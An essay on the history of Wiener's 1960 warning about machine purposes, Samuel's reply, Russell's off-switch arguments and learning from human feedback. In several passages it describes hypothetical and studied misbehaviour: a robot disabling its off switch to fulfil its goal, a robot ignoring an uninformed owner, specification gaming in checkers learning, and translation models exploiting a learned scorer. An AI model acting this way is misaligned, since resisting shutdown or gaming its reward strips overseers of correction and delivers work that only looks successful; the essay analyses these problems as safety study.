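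Wiener illustrated this with locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which a patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound but he can no longer sense the position of his body. He cannot tell whether he is about to fall, so he cannot stand up. Wiener considered this as great a deprivation as paralysis. An owner who has an off switch but doesn't know when to press it has the same problem.

His next example, the sorcerer's apprentice, does not really fit. The apprentice can see the water rising but does not know the word that stops the broom. Wiener imagined him searching his master's books for the charm and drowning before he found it, which is closer to paralysis. The example after that fits exactly. A bottle factory runs on a program for maximum productivity, and an "enormous inventory of unsalable bottles" bankrupts the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

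Wiener gave no figures, so the following are invented. The factory makes 100,000 bottles a month at a cost of 10 cents each. Customers buy 60,000 a month at 15 cents each. V is the number of bottles made, and U is the owner's profit.

| Months before the owner checks | Bottles made | Bottles unsold | Owner's profit | Profit if output had matched demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 40,000 | −$1,000 | $3,000 |
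| 3 | 300,000 | 120,000 | −$3,000 | $9,000 |
| 6 | 600,000 | 240,000 | −$6,000 | $18,000 |

After six months the owner has lost $6,000, when he could have made $18,000. The $24,000 difference is what it cost to make the bottles in his warehouse. By the factory's own measure the half-year was a success, because it made 600,000 bottles instead of the 360,000 needed to match demand.

The owner can recover the money if the bottles will still sell. He can stop the machine for four months, sell the 240,000 bottles for $36,000, and finish the tenth month with a profit of $30,000, the same as he would have earned by matching demand from the start (ignoring warehouse rent). Wiener ruled this out by making the bottles unsalable. Bankruptcy would also prevent it, since an owner who began with $5,000 in cash would have run out after five months, with 200,000 bottles on hand and no way to pay for a sixth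 month of production.

The machine is not fast. Running day and night, it makes 100,000 bottles a month, or about one every 26 seconds. It does not learn or plan, and the owner could have switched it off at any time. It gets ahead of him only because he checks the warehouse just twice a year.

At the end of the article, Wiener generalised this to any two controllers that work on very different time scales, whichever is faster. In his last example, the human is the faster one. Science develops so slowly, he wrote, that fifty years are like a day in a person's life, and each scientist sees only a small part of the process. Scientists who believe their work serves human ends ought to keep checking that belief, but can do so only in part. Wiener argued that even if incomplete knowledge is better than none, it does not follow that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better.

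### The purpose sentence

Just before this discussion of time scales, Wiener drew the moral of the tales in two sentences. In the first, he wrote that when two agencies foreign to each other work towards a common purpose but communicate incompletely about it, people must expect unsatisfactory results. This claim is mild and has no exceptions. The second sentence, which is the famous one, is much stricter but conditional.

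Wiener's warning applies when people use a mechanical agency that they cannot "efficiently interfere" with once they have started it, because its action is so fast and irrevocable that they lack the data to step in before it is complete. In that case, he wrote, they "had better be quite sure" that what they have set the machine to pursue is "the purpose which we really desire", not just a "colorful imitation" of it.

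The sentence therefore leaves people two ways to be safe. They can make sure the purpose is right beforehand, or they can arrange to learn of trouble in time to stop it. The bottle-maker who checks every month can use a crude instruction such as "make as many as possible", because he is $4,000 behind after the first month and can recover that if the surplus still sells. The owner who checks every six months needs a better instruction, such as "make as many as we can sell". In the war game, only the first way is available, so the sentence applies fully.

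Wiener's condition that we be "quite sure" of the purpose is stricter than a requirement that the purpose be correct. An owner who happened to give the right instruction but could not tell whether it was right would still be taking a risk. In another respect, the 1960 condition is weaker than what Wiener wanted in 1949, when he feared that machines would do what people ask and not what they ought to ask. A general who really desires a ruinous war, and states that desire accurately, meets the 1960 condition.

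### How later writers quote it

Some later works, including *The Virtuous Machine* (2018), quote the whole sentence. *Toward Ethical AIED* keeps the condition and the reason for it but drops the word "efficiently". This narrows the condition slightly, since the bottle-maker could interfere but did so too late. The paper cites page 88, but Wiener's article ran from page 1355 to 1358 in *Science*, so the change may come from a reprint.

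A shorter version of Wiener's warning spread among AI researchers. In *Provably Beneficial AI*, a set of slides from January 2017, Russell (2017) keeps the condition as "cannot interfere effectively" but replaces Wiener's reason, speed and missing information, with an ellipsis. His essay for BBVA OpenMind has the same wording.

Three months after the slides, Russell (2017), in *3 principles for creating safer AI*, a TED talk, left out the condition as well. He began the quotation at "We had better be quite sure" and went straight on to King Midas. Russell (2019), in *Provably Beneficial AI*, a later talk with the same title as the slides, began it at the same point. In a clip from a seminar held by the Long Now Foundation, he said in his own words that the purpose in the machine has to be the one people desire, "otherwise we're toast".

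Without its condition, the sentence means that every machine needs a correct purpose, which is false as a general rule. Most machines people use have purposes that are only roughly right, and their owners correct them as they go. Someone who sets a thermostat too high, for example, feels warm and turns it down. The shortened sentence also removes one of Wiener's two ways to be safe. It reduces the problem to stating the purpose well, and gives no reason to have gauges, inspections or an off switch that somebody knows when to use.

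Russell's own argument restores the condition in another form. Later in the TED talk, he described a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee. The robot reasons that it might fail if someone switched it off, so it disables its off switch. As he put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, likewise warns that machines may take preemptive steps to ensure that they achieve their given objective. If this is right, a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective brings about Wiener's condition by itself, so the unconditional sentence is true of such machines, though not of thermostats.

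Russell's reason differs from Wiener's and calls for different evidence. Wiener's applies to any machine that acts faster than its owner can learn what it is doing, even a bottle factory. For Russell's to apply, the machine must have a model of its own off switch and be able to plan around the people who might use it. Doubting that machines will resist correction therefore does not answer Wiener's 1960 article, which describes no machine that resists correction.

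### No will, and no method

In the article, a machine can be dangerous without having a will. Neither the bottle factory nor the war machine has desires or bears malice. Only the slave passage and the references to Butler suggest a struggle for control, and the argument does not depend on them. Russell took the same position in *If We Succeed*, where he argued that the danger does not require a machine consciousness that produces its own objectives, only a highly competent machine and people who cannot specify their preferences completely and correctly.

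The article also gives no method for stating a purpose. *Toward Ethical AIED* finds two questions in Wiener's sentence: what people think the desired purpose is, and how they can make sure that a technology is fit for it. Wiener answered neither. He told his readers to use the full strength of their imagination to examine where new techniques may lead, which is good advice but hard to follow when writing the scoring rules of a war game.

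*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which Russell wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others, returns to "Wiener's warning" in its conclusion and proposes to put no specific purpose into the machine. Instead, the machine tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing at first what the person values, and learns this from what the person does.

Russell's 2019 talk gives a small example of how a person can communicate a purpose to a robot without stating it. The person values a staple at 51 cents and a paperclip at 49 cents, and the robot has no idea which is worth more. The person moves first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. Then the robot makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. Two staples are worth $1.02 and one of each is worth $1.00, so a person who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would then make 90 more, for a total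 of $46.92. If the person makes one of each, the robot infers that the two are worth about the same and makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.00.

This moves Wiener's difficulty to the rule the robot uses to infer the person's preferences from behaviour. The robot still has a stated purpose, which is to serve those preferences, but the rule can be wrong. *If We Succeed* mentions a machine that watches somebody lose at chess, assumes that people always act rationally, and concludes that the player wanted to lose.

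The same approach offers an answer to Wiener's claim about intelligence and subservience. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot thinks its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. If it acts at once, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. If it waits for an owner who knows what the plan is worth, the owner will allow a good plan and switch the robot off before a bad one, so the robot can expect 0.6 × 10 = 6. An intelligent robot will therefore choose to defer. Russell explained in the TED talk that this incentive depends on the robot's uncertainty, since a robot certain that its plan was good would gain nothing by waiting.

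The calculation also assumes that the owner can judge the plan in time. If he is as badly informed as Wiener's bottle-maker and can only guess, he will let the plan go ahead half the time, regardless of its worth. The expected value is then 1 if the robot waits and 2 if it acts, so by its own estimate the robot serves him better by ignoring him.

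## Arthur Samuel's refutation, 1960 to 1981

Wiener's main evidence that machines can escape their makers' control was a program that learned to play checkers. Arthur Samuel (1901–1990), who wrote the program, thought Wiener had drawn the wrong lesson from it. Samuel was an electrical engineer who, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Lee Samuel*, spent 18 years at Bell Telephone Laboratories and worked for IBM from 1949 to 1966. On 16 September 1960, four months after Wiener's article, *Science* printed Samuel's reply under Wiener's title with the words "A Refutation" added. Much of the dispute depends on how the program worked.

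### How the program chose a move

Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), estimated that exploring every path through a game would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move. A machine that considered three choices every billionth of a second would need 10²¹ centuries. His program instead looked a few moves ahead, going further when captures were pending, and gave each position it reached a score:

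score = (weight × piece advantage) + (weight × second feature) + (weight × third feature) + …

Each feature compares the two sides, for example in how freely their pieces can move. A king counts as one and a half ordinary pieces.

The program chose its move by *minimax*, working backwards from the scored positions and assuming that the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the program. It could not just aim for the position with the highest score, because the opponent would have to help it get there. Suppose, with invented figures, that the program can make move A or move B. After A, the opponent's replies leave the program one or two pieces down. After B, they leave it level or one piece up. The worst result of A is −2 and the worst result of B is 0, so the program plays B.

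### How it learned

Samuel tried two kinds of learning. In the first, the program stored the positions it encountered with their scores, then looked up those scores instead of recalculating them. With about 53,000 positions on tape, it played openings well but hardly improved in the middle game. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice.

The second kind, which changed the weights, matters more to the dispute. Samuel wrote a list of 38 features besides piece advantage, and the program used 16 of them at a time. He did not know how much each one mattered, or even whether some of them helped or hurt the side that had them. To find out, he had the program play against itself as two players, Alpha, which adjusted its weights during the game, and Beta, which kept the same weights.

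Alpha's only measure of whether its weights were good was the score it was trying to improve. Samuel got round this by relying on the fact that a crude score becomes more trustworthy when the program looks further ahead. Alpha scored a position, played on, looked ahead, and compared the new score with the old one. If a position had scored 6 (8 for freedom of movement and −2 for control of the centre) and the later score was 10, Alpha had undervalued it. Freedom of movement should then count for more and control of the centre for less. Alpha made such changes gradually, by keeping a running record of which features tended to move the score in the right direction.

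If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. After three losses, the program set Alpha's heaviest weight to zero to get it unstuck. In the first series of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. It played extremely poorly at first, but by the end people called it "a better-than-average player". At least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point, and two of them later held it again with the opposite sign. Samuel then made the learning steadier, and in the first 28 games of a second series Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. He concluded that a program could learn in 8 or 10 hours of machine time to play better than the person who wrote it.

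### What Samuel had to supply by hand

Samuel did not let the program change the sign of the piece-advantage term, which he set so that having more pieces than the opponent counted as good. If he had reversed the sign, the program would have played give-away checkers, in which each side tries to lose its pieces. In the example above, the worst result of A would become +1 and the worst result of B would become −1, so the program would play A and give its pieces away. Practice would not correct this, because such a program "can only learn to play a better and better give-away game", Samuel wrote. He called the sign one of the instructions that define the machine's task.

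He also had to give the program what he called a sense of direction. Two kings nearly always beat one king, so once the program had stored enough of these positions, every move it considered led to a position marked as winning. The scores did not distinguish a move that finished the game from one that wasted time. Samuel solved this by moving a position's score slightly toward zero for each move it lay ahead of the current position. If a certain win scores 100 and each move takes off 1, a win three moves away scores 97 and a win nine moves away scores 91, so the program chooses the quicker win. When it is losing, the same rule makes it choose −91 over −97, which delays defeat. Several of Samuel's early attempts at learning failed because he had not handled this properly.

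In the terms used for the pothole machine, the stated purpose V was to reach positions marked as winning, and the intended purpose U was to win. A program could satisfy V indefinitely without winning by moving its kings back and forth.

In a footnote, Samuel pointed out a subtler flaw. Alpha's learning rewarded agreement between its present score and its later one. A program could achieve perfect agreement by keeping only features that never change and have nothing to do with good play, such as the number of squares on the board. Samuel prevented this by forcing the piece-advantage term to stay in the score. He did not report that the program had ever done this, but he had described what researchers now call specification gaming, and a guard against it, a year before he replied to Wiener.

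The program's weights and moves therefore surprised Samuel, but its purpose remained the one he had given it. This was safe in checkers because the rules define winning, and anyone who watched one game of give-away would have known that the sign was wrong. Samuel listed a definite goal and definite rules among the conditions for a suitable problem, and noted that many economically important problems lack definite rules.

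### The reply in Science

Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* prints excerpts that outline the reply's argument. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will, and that, apart from an occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that somebody has not put in. Pessimists Archive, a project on past panics about technology, includes the words "Wiener to the contrary" when it quotes the same sentence. Samuel added that the intentions a machine seems to have are either "the intentions of the human programmer, as specified in advance", or subsidiary intentions that the machine derives from these by rules the programmer also specified.

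Samuel accepted that machines might become much more powerful. Burck (1964) reported in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?* that Samuel expected programs to modify their own rules, modify the way they modify them, and even design more powerful machines. But Samuel insisted that machines could do none of this until people had shown them how to proceed. In *Science* he concluded that anyone who thought otherwise must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion.

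Samuel was right that nothing in his program amounted to a will. Alpha had no feelings about losing, and Samuel could return it to an earlier state by hand whenever its learning went wrong. Wiener had invited this reply by comparing machines to genies and clever slaves, but his argument did not require a machine to have a will.

The claim that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in can mean that every move follows from the program and the data, which is true of the checkers program. It can also mean that the programmer knows what will come out, which Samuel's 1959 paper contradicts. Samuel supplied a list of features and a rule for adjusting their weights, and the program produced weights that he could not have written down himself. Wiener's argument about interference depends only on this second meaning.

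Samuel explained to Burck why the program beat him. It used no technique unknown to people, but its memory, accuracy and speed let it complete in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years. This explanation makes the machine less mysterious, but it also means that nobody could check the analysis before the program moved, which was Wiener's worry about fast machines.

### Specified and wanted

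Samuel's phrase "as specified in advance" supplies a premise of the purpose problem. If a machine acts on an intention that somebody specified, and has no will or understanding of its own with which to correct it, then it will also act on any mistake in the specification. A human servant told to lose at checkers might ask whether his employer meant it, whereas a program with the wrong sign in its scoring would give its pieces away without asking.

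Samuel held that machines do what people put into them, except for rare malfunctions. During part of the second series of his own tests, a programming error stopped Beta from taking over Alpha's weights. Samuel did not want this, but the computer was working properly and did exactly what was on the tape. He had to warn readers that the results of the two series were not strictly comparable. The error did little harm because he found it and it affected only a table of checkers results.

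The subsidiary intentions raise a similar difficulty. A checkers program that aims to win will also aim to gain kings, and nobody objects to that. Russell's coffee-fetching robot derives the intention to disable its off switch from its stated purpose by ordinary planning, just as Samuel described, but no one who built it would have wanted that result. An intention can therefore be traced back to a programmer who would not approve of it.

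For the same reason, Wiener's readers could believe that a machine follows its instructions perfectly and still expect the instructions to cause trouble, without believing in magic or denying free will.

### Who answers for the result

Samuel's best point is that if the intentions in a machine come from people, people have to answer for what it does. When the road machine disconnects the complaints line, city hall cannot say that the machine decided to. People chose to score it on complaints, connected it to the telephones, and failed to look at the roads. Saying that the machine has a will of its own gives them an excuse. Wiener agreed, having written in 1954 that the danger comes from what people make of the machine.

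Responsibility does not guarantee control, however. Wiener's bottle-maker is entirely responsible for his unsold stock and still goes bankrupt. Samuel seems to have thought that control would come with the knowledge needed to build such machines. He told Burck that teaching a machine to be intelligent takes "a higher order of intelligence, or at least of understanding" than duplicating that intelligence does. According to Burck, Samuel also believed that people would be better able to control a mechanical brain as they came to understand it.

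The checkers program counts against this. Samuel knew how Alpha adjusted its weights, because he had written the procedure, but he did not know beforehand which weights it would reach. After the first series, he needed a detailed analysis of the games to establish that Alpha had learned at all, and he found its learning erratic.

Samuel also writes of "the human programmer", as though there were only one. That was nearly true in his own case, since he did most of the detailed programming himself. In a passage Burck quotes, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two leading AI researchers at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, imagined a very large program that many people had written independently over a long period, and that could modify itself based on experience. They used this example to argue that machines could be creative. It is hard to say whose intentions such a program would carry out,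 since its programmers might have wanted different things and not known what the others had added.

### Reception in the 1960s

Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces newspaper clippings covering both sides, including "Machines That Think Held Evil", about Wiener, and a 1960 report headed "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat To Taking Over Man's World". The second headline attributed the reply to IBM, which sold computers. Samuel had an interest in reassuring the public, but he also knew the program better than anyone else, and his connection to IBM doesn't weaken his argument.

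Samuel kept to his position in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), an article for social scientists. He wrote that the subject was "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and that it promised to reduce technological unemployment rather than add to it.

Burck placed Samuel near the middle of a field whose members disagreed sharply. Newell and Simon took a more extreme position, arguing that a person is no less determinate than a computer, since genes program him at birth and experience programs him afterwards. Samuel had presented the idea that human will is an illusion as one no sensible reader would accept, but Newell and Simon, two of the best-known people in his field, were prepared to accept something close to it.

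Samuel himself made one apparent exception, acknowledging to Burck that people might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of them. He thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night, because nobody knew enough about how the brain's cells connect. Burck added that copying the brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, but his own figures of 10 billion cells at 5 cents each and an average of 100 connections per cell at 1 cent each come to about $10.5 billion. In 1964, Samuel's argument about lack of knowledge was stronger than Burck's argument about cost. But it applied to machines that people would have to understand before building them, and in 1959 Samuel had described another approach, training a randomly connected network by reward and punishment. He set it aside as impractical for the time being, and present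 AI systems descend from it.

The psychologist Ulric Neisser nearly reversed Samuel's reassurance, since on his view a machine's lack of a human will is part of the danger. If machines thought as people do, he said, people would have no more reason to fear them than to fear one another. He was worried because a computer pursues only the problem it has been given, whereas a person serves many motives at once, even when he believes he is concentrating on one. Neisser thought this difference harmless in technical work, where the test of success is simple, but extremely important in business, military and moral decisions, where people's standards are as complicated as their motives.

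Burck also described an article in *Science* by David L. Johnson of the University of Washington and the Seattle psychologist Arthur L. Kobler. Their example was a computer that plots the route of a new highway from physical factors, without accounting for how ugly the result will be. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the ugliness is an attribute that the proxy leaves out. Johnson and Kobler feared that the machine's neat answers would encourage people to skip value judgements and escape responsibility, and that military systems would react too fast for the officers nominally in charge. They urged caution "until we can determine more perfectly what we want from the machines". Samuel's reply does not address these concerns, because none of them depends on machines having wills.

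Burck found their case one-sided because it rested on supposition instead of experience, although he thought only fools would ignore it. He argued that a company that handed its judgement to a machine would soon lose to cleverer competitors. This is a fair answer for the bottle factory, whose owner bears the loss from his own mistake, but it is much less convincing for the highway, since the people who have to look at it are not the ones who saved money on the route.

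Wiener had little standing among AI researchers by the end of the 1960s. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, an MIT memo, Papert (1968) defended him against the charge that he had exaggerated the strength of chess programs. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had quoted Wiener's praise of the programs but left out the next sentence, where Wiener said that when they go wrong they "will go very wrong and commit absurdities". Papert added that the matter was unimportant because Wiener was not a leader in programmed artificial intelligence.

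The memo also contains evidence against Wiener, who had said that checkers programs were recognised as playing better than a master until the endgame. Samuel had claimed much less for his own program in 1959, when some fairly good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable". Wiener overstated the evidence, but a weaker program would have served his argument equally well, because his bottle factory example does not depend on a machine's skill at checkers.

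### Samuel's comments of 1981

More than twenty years after the exchange, the mathematician Pesi Masani, who was editing Wiener's collected works, asked Samuel to comment on Wiener's 1952 paper "The Future of Automatic Machinery". Samuel was then 79 and at Stanford University. In a letter of 4 March 1981, Samuel (1981) told Masani that he disagreed with Wiener so much that he had found it very difficult to write a satisfactory review. The file containing the letter also includes several drafts of his comments.

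Samuel called the 1952 paper level-headed and contrasted it with Wiener's later writing, above all the 1960 article, in which he saw "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He found it ironic that Wiener, who died in 1964, had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified" and that the computer would contribute so much to human progress. He wrote that people who followed Wiener did science and civilisation a disservice by "flaying the computer for man's failings".

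Wiener's view in the paper is indeed milder. In a passage Samuel quoted, Wiener wrote that if people accept their primacy over their means of production, the age of the machine may be one of the greatest periods of human prosperity and culture. But Samuel was wrong to treat Wiener's fears as a later development, because Wiener had already voiced them in an unpublished 1949 essay and in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He was both hopeful and alarmed in those years, depending partly on whether he expected people to use the machines well.

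Samuel praised the milder view but also undercut its basis. He explained that Wiener had been complacent in 1952 because he believed that computers would always be far less complex than the brain. Samuel pointed out that by 1981 engineers expected to fit a million circuit elements on a chip one centimetre square, and the gap had narrowed greatly. He wrote that these developments would have made Wiener's obsession much worse. Samuel nevertheless held that the conclusion was still valid.

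Events up to 1981 partly support Samuel. Wiener had written that Butler's catastrophe, the rule of machines over people, was coming nearer, but two decades later computers were mostly storing and processing information. This is evidence against a forecast of general disaster, but much weaker evidence against Wiener's conditional warning about machines that people cannot efficiently interfere with. A payroll computer is not such a machine, since a clerk who gets a wrong figure from it can usually correct it the next month.

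Samuel endorsed Wiener's conclusion that machines have no independent will with which to threaten humanity, and are dangerous only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel read this as support for his 1960 reply, and it does support him on the question of will. But asking a machine for the wrong thing is one of those shortcomings, as Wiener's example of the bottle factory shows.

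## Who judges the machine's success in God & Golem, Inc. (1964)

Wiener's last book, *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), grew out of lectures he gave at Yale in January 1962 and a seminar near Paris that summer. The golem of the title is the clay man that Rabbi Löw of Prague brought to life with incantations in the legend. Wiener asked, among other things, whether a creator can play a serious game against his own creature, as God does against the Devil in the Book of Job. He thought Samuel had done so with his checkers program, and had lost to it for a while.

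Wiener answered the main point of Samuel's refutation without mentioning the refutation itself. He accepted that in one sense the designer puts all of a machine's unexpected intelligence into it, but denied that the designer must have foreseen every habit the machine acquires, since a designer who had would have no trouble beating the machine. He also added, as he had not in his 1960 article, that Samuel was not an expert at checkers and could beat the program again after some instruction and practice.

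### The criterion of merit

In 1960 Wiener had described how game machines learn, and in the book he defined learning in general. An organised system turns incoming messages into outgoing ones by some rule. It learns if its performance is judged by a "criterion of merit" and the rule changes in ways that tend to improve performance by that criterion. In the terms used for the pothole machine, the criterion is V, and U does not appear in the definition. A checkers program with Samuel's sign reversed, which gets better at giving its pieces away, therefore fully meets the definition.

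Wiener's example is a game-playing machine that weights command of the board, mobility and number of pieces in the ratio 9:4:4, and might do better with 10:3:2. In an invented case, move A gains one unit of command, and move B gains two units of mobility and one piece. Under the old weights A scores 9 and B scores 12, so the machine plays B. Under the new weights A scores 10 and B scores 8, so it plays A. The machine tests its weights against its record of wins and losses, but has no further standard for judging the record itself.

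A checkers player may be in great doubt about how to win, but even a child can tell whether the player has won. Wiener thought a machine could take over any function that has such a clear-cut, objective test of success. His opposite example was the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the balls are hedgehogs that unroll themselves and the Queen of Hearts keeps changing the rules. Winning has no meaning in that game, so nobody can learn to play it well.

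The difficult cases lie in between, where somebody has put a precise number on something vague. Wiener complained that economists did this. He pointed out that steel production figures change their meaning with every new process and competing material, and that even the first aluminium skyscraper would affect all future demand for structural steel. He called precise formulas for such loosely defined quantities a sham. His complaint was about economists, but it matters more for learning machines. No machine can learn the Queen's croquet, but if somebody adds a scoreboard that counts hoops, a machine can learn to raise the count, whether or not anyone still thinks the count measures good play.

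### Survival and the definition of victory

In 1954, Wiener described only machines that cannot learn as literal-minded. In the second edition of *Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1961), which added a chapter on learning machines, he described those as literal-minded too. He stated the idea most fully in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), where he wrote that magic, if it grants anything at all, grants the literal request and not "what you should have asked for or what you intend". He expected the same of automation, especially of machines that learn.

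With the words "should have asked for", Wiener returns to his wider warning of 1949 that people may ask for exactly what they want and be wrong to want it. His 1960 condition had left out this problem, which a more careful statement of the goal does not solve.

The example is again the war game. A machine that plays for victory will pursue it even if that means exterminating its own side, unless the programmer has included survival in the definition of victory. In 1960 Wiener had not explained why anybody would leave out something so obvious. In 1961 he blamed self-deception, the prejudices and emotional compromises that let people call destruction victory. In 1964 he added careers and money. Planners who predict the least damage pass for patriots, while generals stand to lose their purpose and missile companies their market if nuclear war makes no sense. Nobody has fought a war in which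 both sides used atomic weapons, so there is no experience against which to check optimistic predictions. On this account, V differs from U in a predictable direction, towards whatever the people who define V would like to be true.

Writing survival into the definition does not solve the problem either. If the programmers count the country as surviving as long as it has a government, a strike that leaves three hundred officials alive in a bunker meets the condition. If they instead require that half the population live, the machine can sacrifice the other half for points. In a newsletter essay, Arbesman reads the passage as an early discussion of AI alignment and takes the monkey's paw to show how hard it is to know in advance what one wants and means.

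### Correcting a wish while it comes true

People often ask for the wrong thing and usually come to little harm, because they correct the request as it is being carried out. Wiener explained this as feedback. A person compares his progress with what he expected, and because the feedback "goes through us" he can turn back. A man with only a rough idea of the suit he wants can ask for shorter sleeves at the first fitting and a looser jacket at the second. If the tailor shows him nothing until it is too late for changes, he needs to have described the suit correctly at the start.

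Wiener argued that the danger rises when a process is indirect and its success stays unclear until the very end. He thought it rises greatly when the builders put the feedback inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. Such feedback corrects errors in reaching V but cannot correct V. He wrote that he would hate to ride on the first trial of a car with photoelectric steering unless it had a handle he could use to take over if he found himself heading for a tree. Unlike the driver in his 1960 article, who hits the wall because he reacts too slowly, this passenger sees the tree in time and needs only the handle.

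Designers who take people out of the loop also take on more work than they may expect. A person who stays in the loop can get by with what Wiener called "a tentative foresight", planning up to a point and dealing with difficulties as they arise. If the machine runs to the end alone, its designers have to foresee every step before they start it.

### Dangers without labels

Wiener described a great vogue at the time for "fail-safe" devices, especially as a protection against atomic war. A fail-safe device directs a failure into a harmless form rather than preventing it. If a pump is going to break down, for example, it is often much better for it to empty itself than to explode under pressure. Wiener considered the technique legitimate and useful against a particular danger that people understand, but of very little value against one they have not recognised. He wrote that such dangers "do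 not bear a label on their face". He granted that fail-safes might be necessary to avoid a catastrophe, but he did not consider them a sufficient precaution.

The purpose problem is another reason, though he did not mention it. A fail-safe acts when a machine fails, and a machine that achieves its stated purpose has not failed. A valve can open when the pressure in a pump climbs too high, but no fail-safe trips when the road machine disconnects the complaints line, because its readings are all excellent. The handle in the car is a better defence because it works even if the designers never thought of trees, although it requires a passenger who is looking out of the window.

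Wiener concluded that as engineers become better at achieving human purposes, they must get used to formulating them. He thought a partial view of what people want had done relatively little harm only because people lacked the means to act on it fully. One of his examples came from a dinner with doctors who looked forward to a time when nobody would die of old age. "Prolong life" is a good rule for doctors who can seldom follow it for long. Wiener argued that if they could always follow it, humanity could not survive long. Doctors would then have to decide whose life to let end, and patients might come to see every doctor as an eventual executioner. The doctors' new power would make the same rule a bad statement of what people want.

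### The gadget worshipper

Some people would rather not judge the machine's results at all. Wiener called them gadget worshippers and said they existed under both capitalism and communism. Such a man is impatient with human unreliability and surrounds himself with meek subordinates. He is delighted to learn that a machine can do their work, because it never talks back. If his purposes are bad, the machine will not give him even "a questioning glance".

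Wiener thought the desire to escape responsibility for a terrible decision also played a considerable part, though he admitted this motive was harder to establish in any particular case. People who want to escape responsibility leave the decision to chance, to their superiors, or to a device they cannot fully understand but presume to be objective. Shipwrecked sailors draw lots to decide whom they will eat first. The men who equip a firing squad put some blanks among the live cartridges. Wiener expected the official who pushes the button in an atomic war to ease his conscience in the same way.

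The questioning glance would also have warned the gadget worshipper that V and U might no longer match. An employer who replaces his clerks with a machine loses that warning unless he builds in a substitute.

### The translator as critic

Wiener's remedy was to divide the work between people and machines, leaving to people whatever involves vague ideas that nobody has yet defined. One of his examples was an artificial hand he was working on with colleagues, in which the machine does the gripping and the wearer receives the feedback. Electrodes pick up signals from the muscles in the stump of the forearm to control the hand's motors. Pressure gauges in the fingers could then drive vibrators against the skin, so that the wearer learns to feel what he is holding.

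Translation was a harder case. The United States and Russia each wanted to know what the other was saying, but there were too few competent translators, and nobody yet trusted a translating machine on important matters. A learning machine would need a criterion of good translation. Wiener thought this could come from either a complete set of rules that anybody could apply objectively or some agency that could judge without such rules. The normal standard, U, is that readers of the translation should get the same impression as readers of the original, which is difficult to measure.

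He therefore offered a test that he called necessary but not sufficient. One machine translates an English text into Danish, and a second, independent machine translates the Danish back into English. A person who knows English must recognise the result as equivalent to the original.

This back-translation test is attractive because its judge needs no Danish, but a bad translation can pass it. Suppose the first machine translates "he kicked the bucket" word for word as "han sparkede til spanden", and the second, equally literal, turns this back into the original sentence. The English judge is satisfied, but a Danish reader would take the translation to mean that somebody kicked a pail. The test can also reject a good translation, a possibility Wiener did not discuss. The Danish idiom for dying is to put down one's clogs. If the first machine uses it and the second translates it word for word,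 the judge will reject the result. Passing the test is therefore necessary for a good translation only if the second machine is a good one.

Wiener did not believe that linguists could write rules precise enough for a machine to apply the test by itself, then or in the foreseeable future. Even a small chance of error could have grave consequences if a policy depended on the translation. He wanted an expert human translator to act as critic and teach the machine through exercises, as a schoolteacher teaches pupils. The machine might also offer many grammatical versions of a sentence and leave the critic to choose the one that best fits the sense. The translation office would still need a linguist whose judgement it could trust, but he might handle considerably more text.

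He thought the same argument applied with equal or greater force to medical diagnosis. A machine may help pick out the signs a doctor will use. But if it completes diagnoses without the doctor as a closed and permanent policy, it will sooner or later produce "much ill health and many deaths".

However, a critic has to know the subject, and Wiener repeated that there are no experts in atomic warfare. His remedy is therefore unavailable in the case that frightened him most. He also did not think experts could settle a criterion permanently. He wrote that people must keep adapting the machine to present conditions, because no single period is wise enough to decide for later ones.

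### Training on human judgements today

Developers now train many AI systems on human judgements. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, a model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and developers use its scores to train the model that writes the answers. *RIVAL* (2025), a paper on training translation systems, describes a scoring system called ReMedy that learns from similar comparisons of translations because ratings on an absolute scale are noisy.

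This is close to Wiener's plan. The machine offers alternatives, people choose between them, and their choices supply a criterion that nobody could have written out as rules. Wiener even thought the machine might eventually learn enough to do without the critic, except perhaps for an occasional refresher course. But his critic reads the translations the office will use. In the present method, people judge only a sample, and a learned scorer stands in for them during the rest of the training, which puts the feedback loop back inside the machine.

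In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) studied what can happen when a translation model is trained on another model's scores. For the reward they used MetricX, a scoring model that had agreed with human ratings more closely than its rivals. It can judge a translation from the source sentence alone, on a scale from −25 to a perfect 0. For an English sentence about gymnastics that needed a Chinese translation, MetricX gave −2.36 to a Korean translation, −3.08 to an English paraphrase, and −2.05 to a Chinese version with an invented clause at the end. Training on such scores made these faults worse. In some languages the translation model ended up repeating the source sentence, which a scorer of this kind can rate as perfect.

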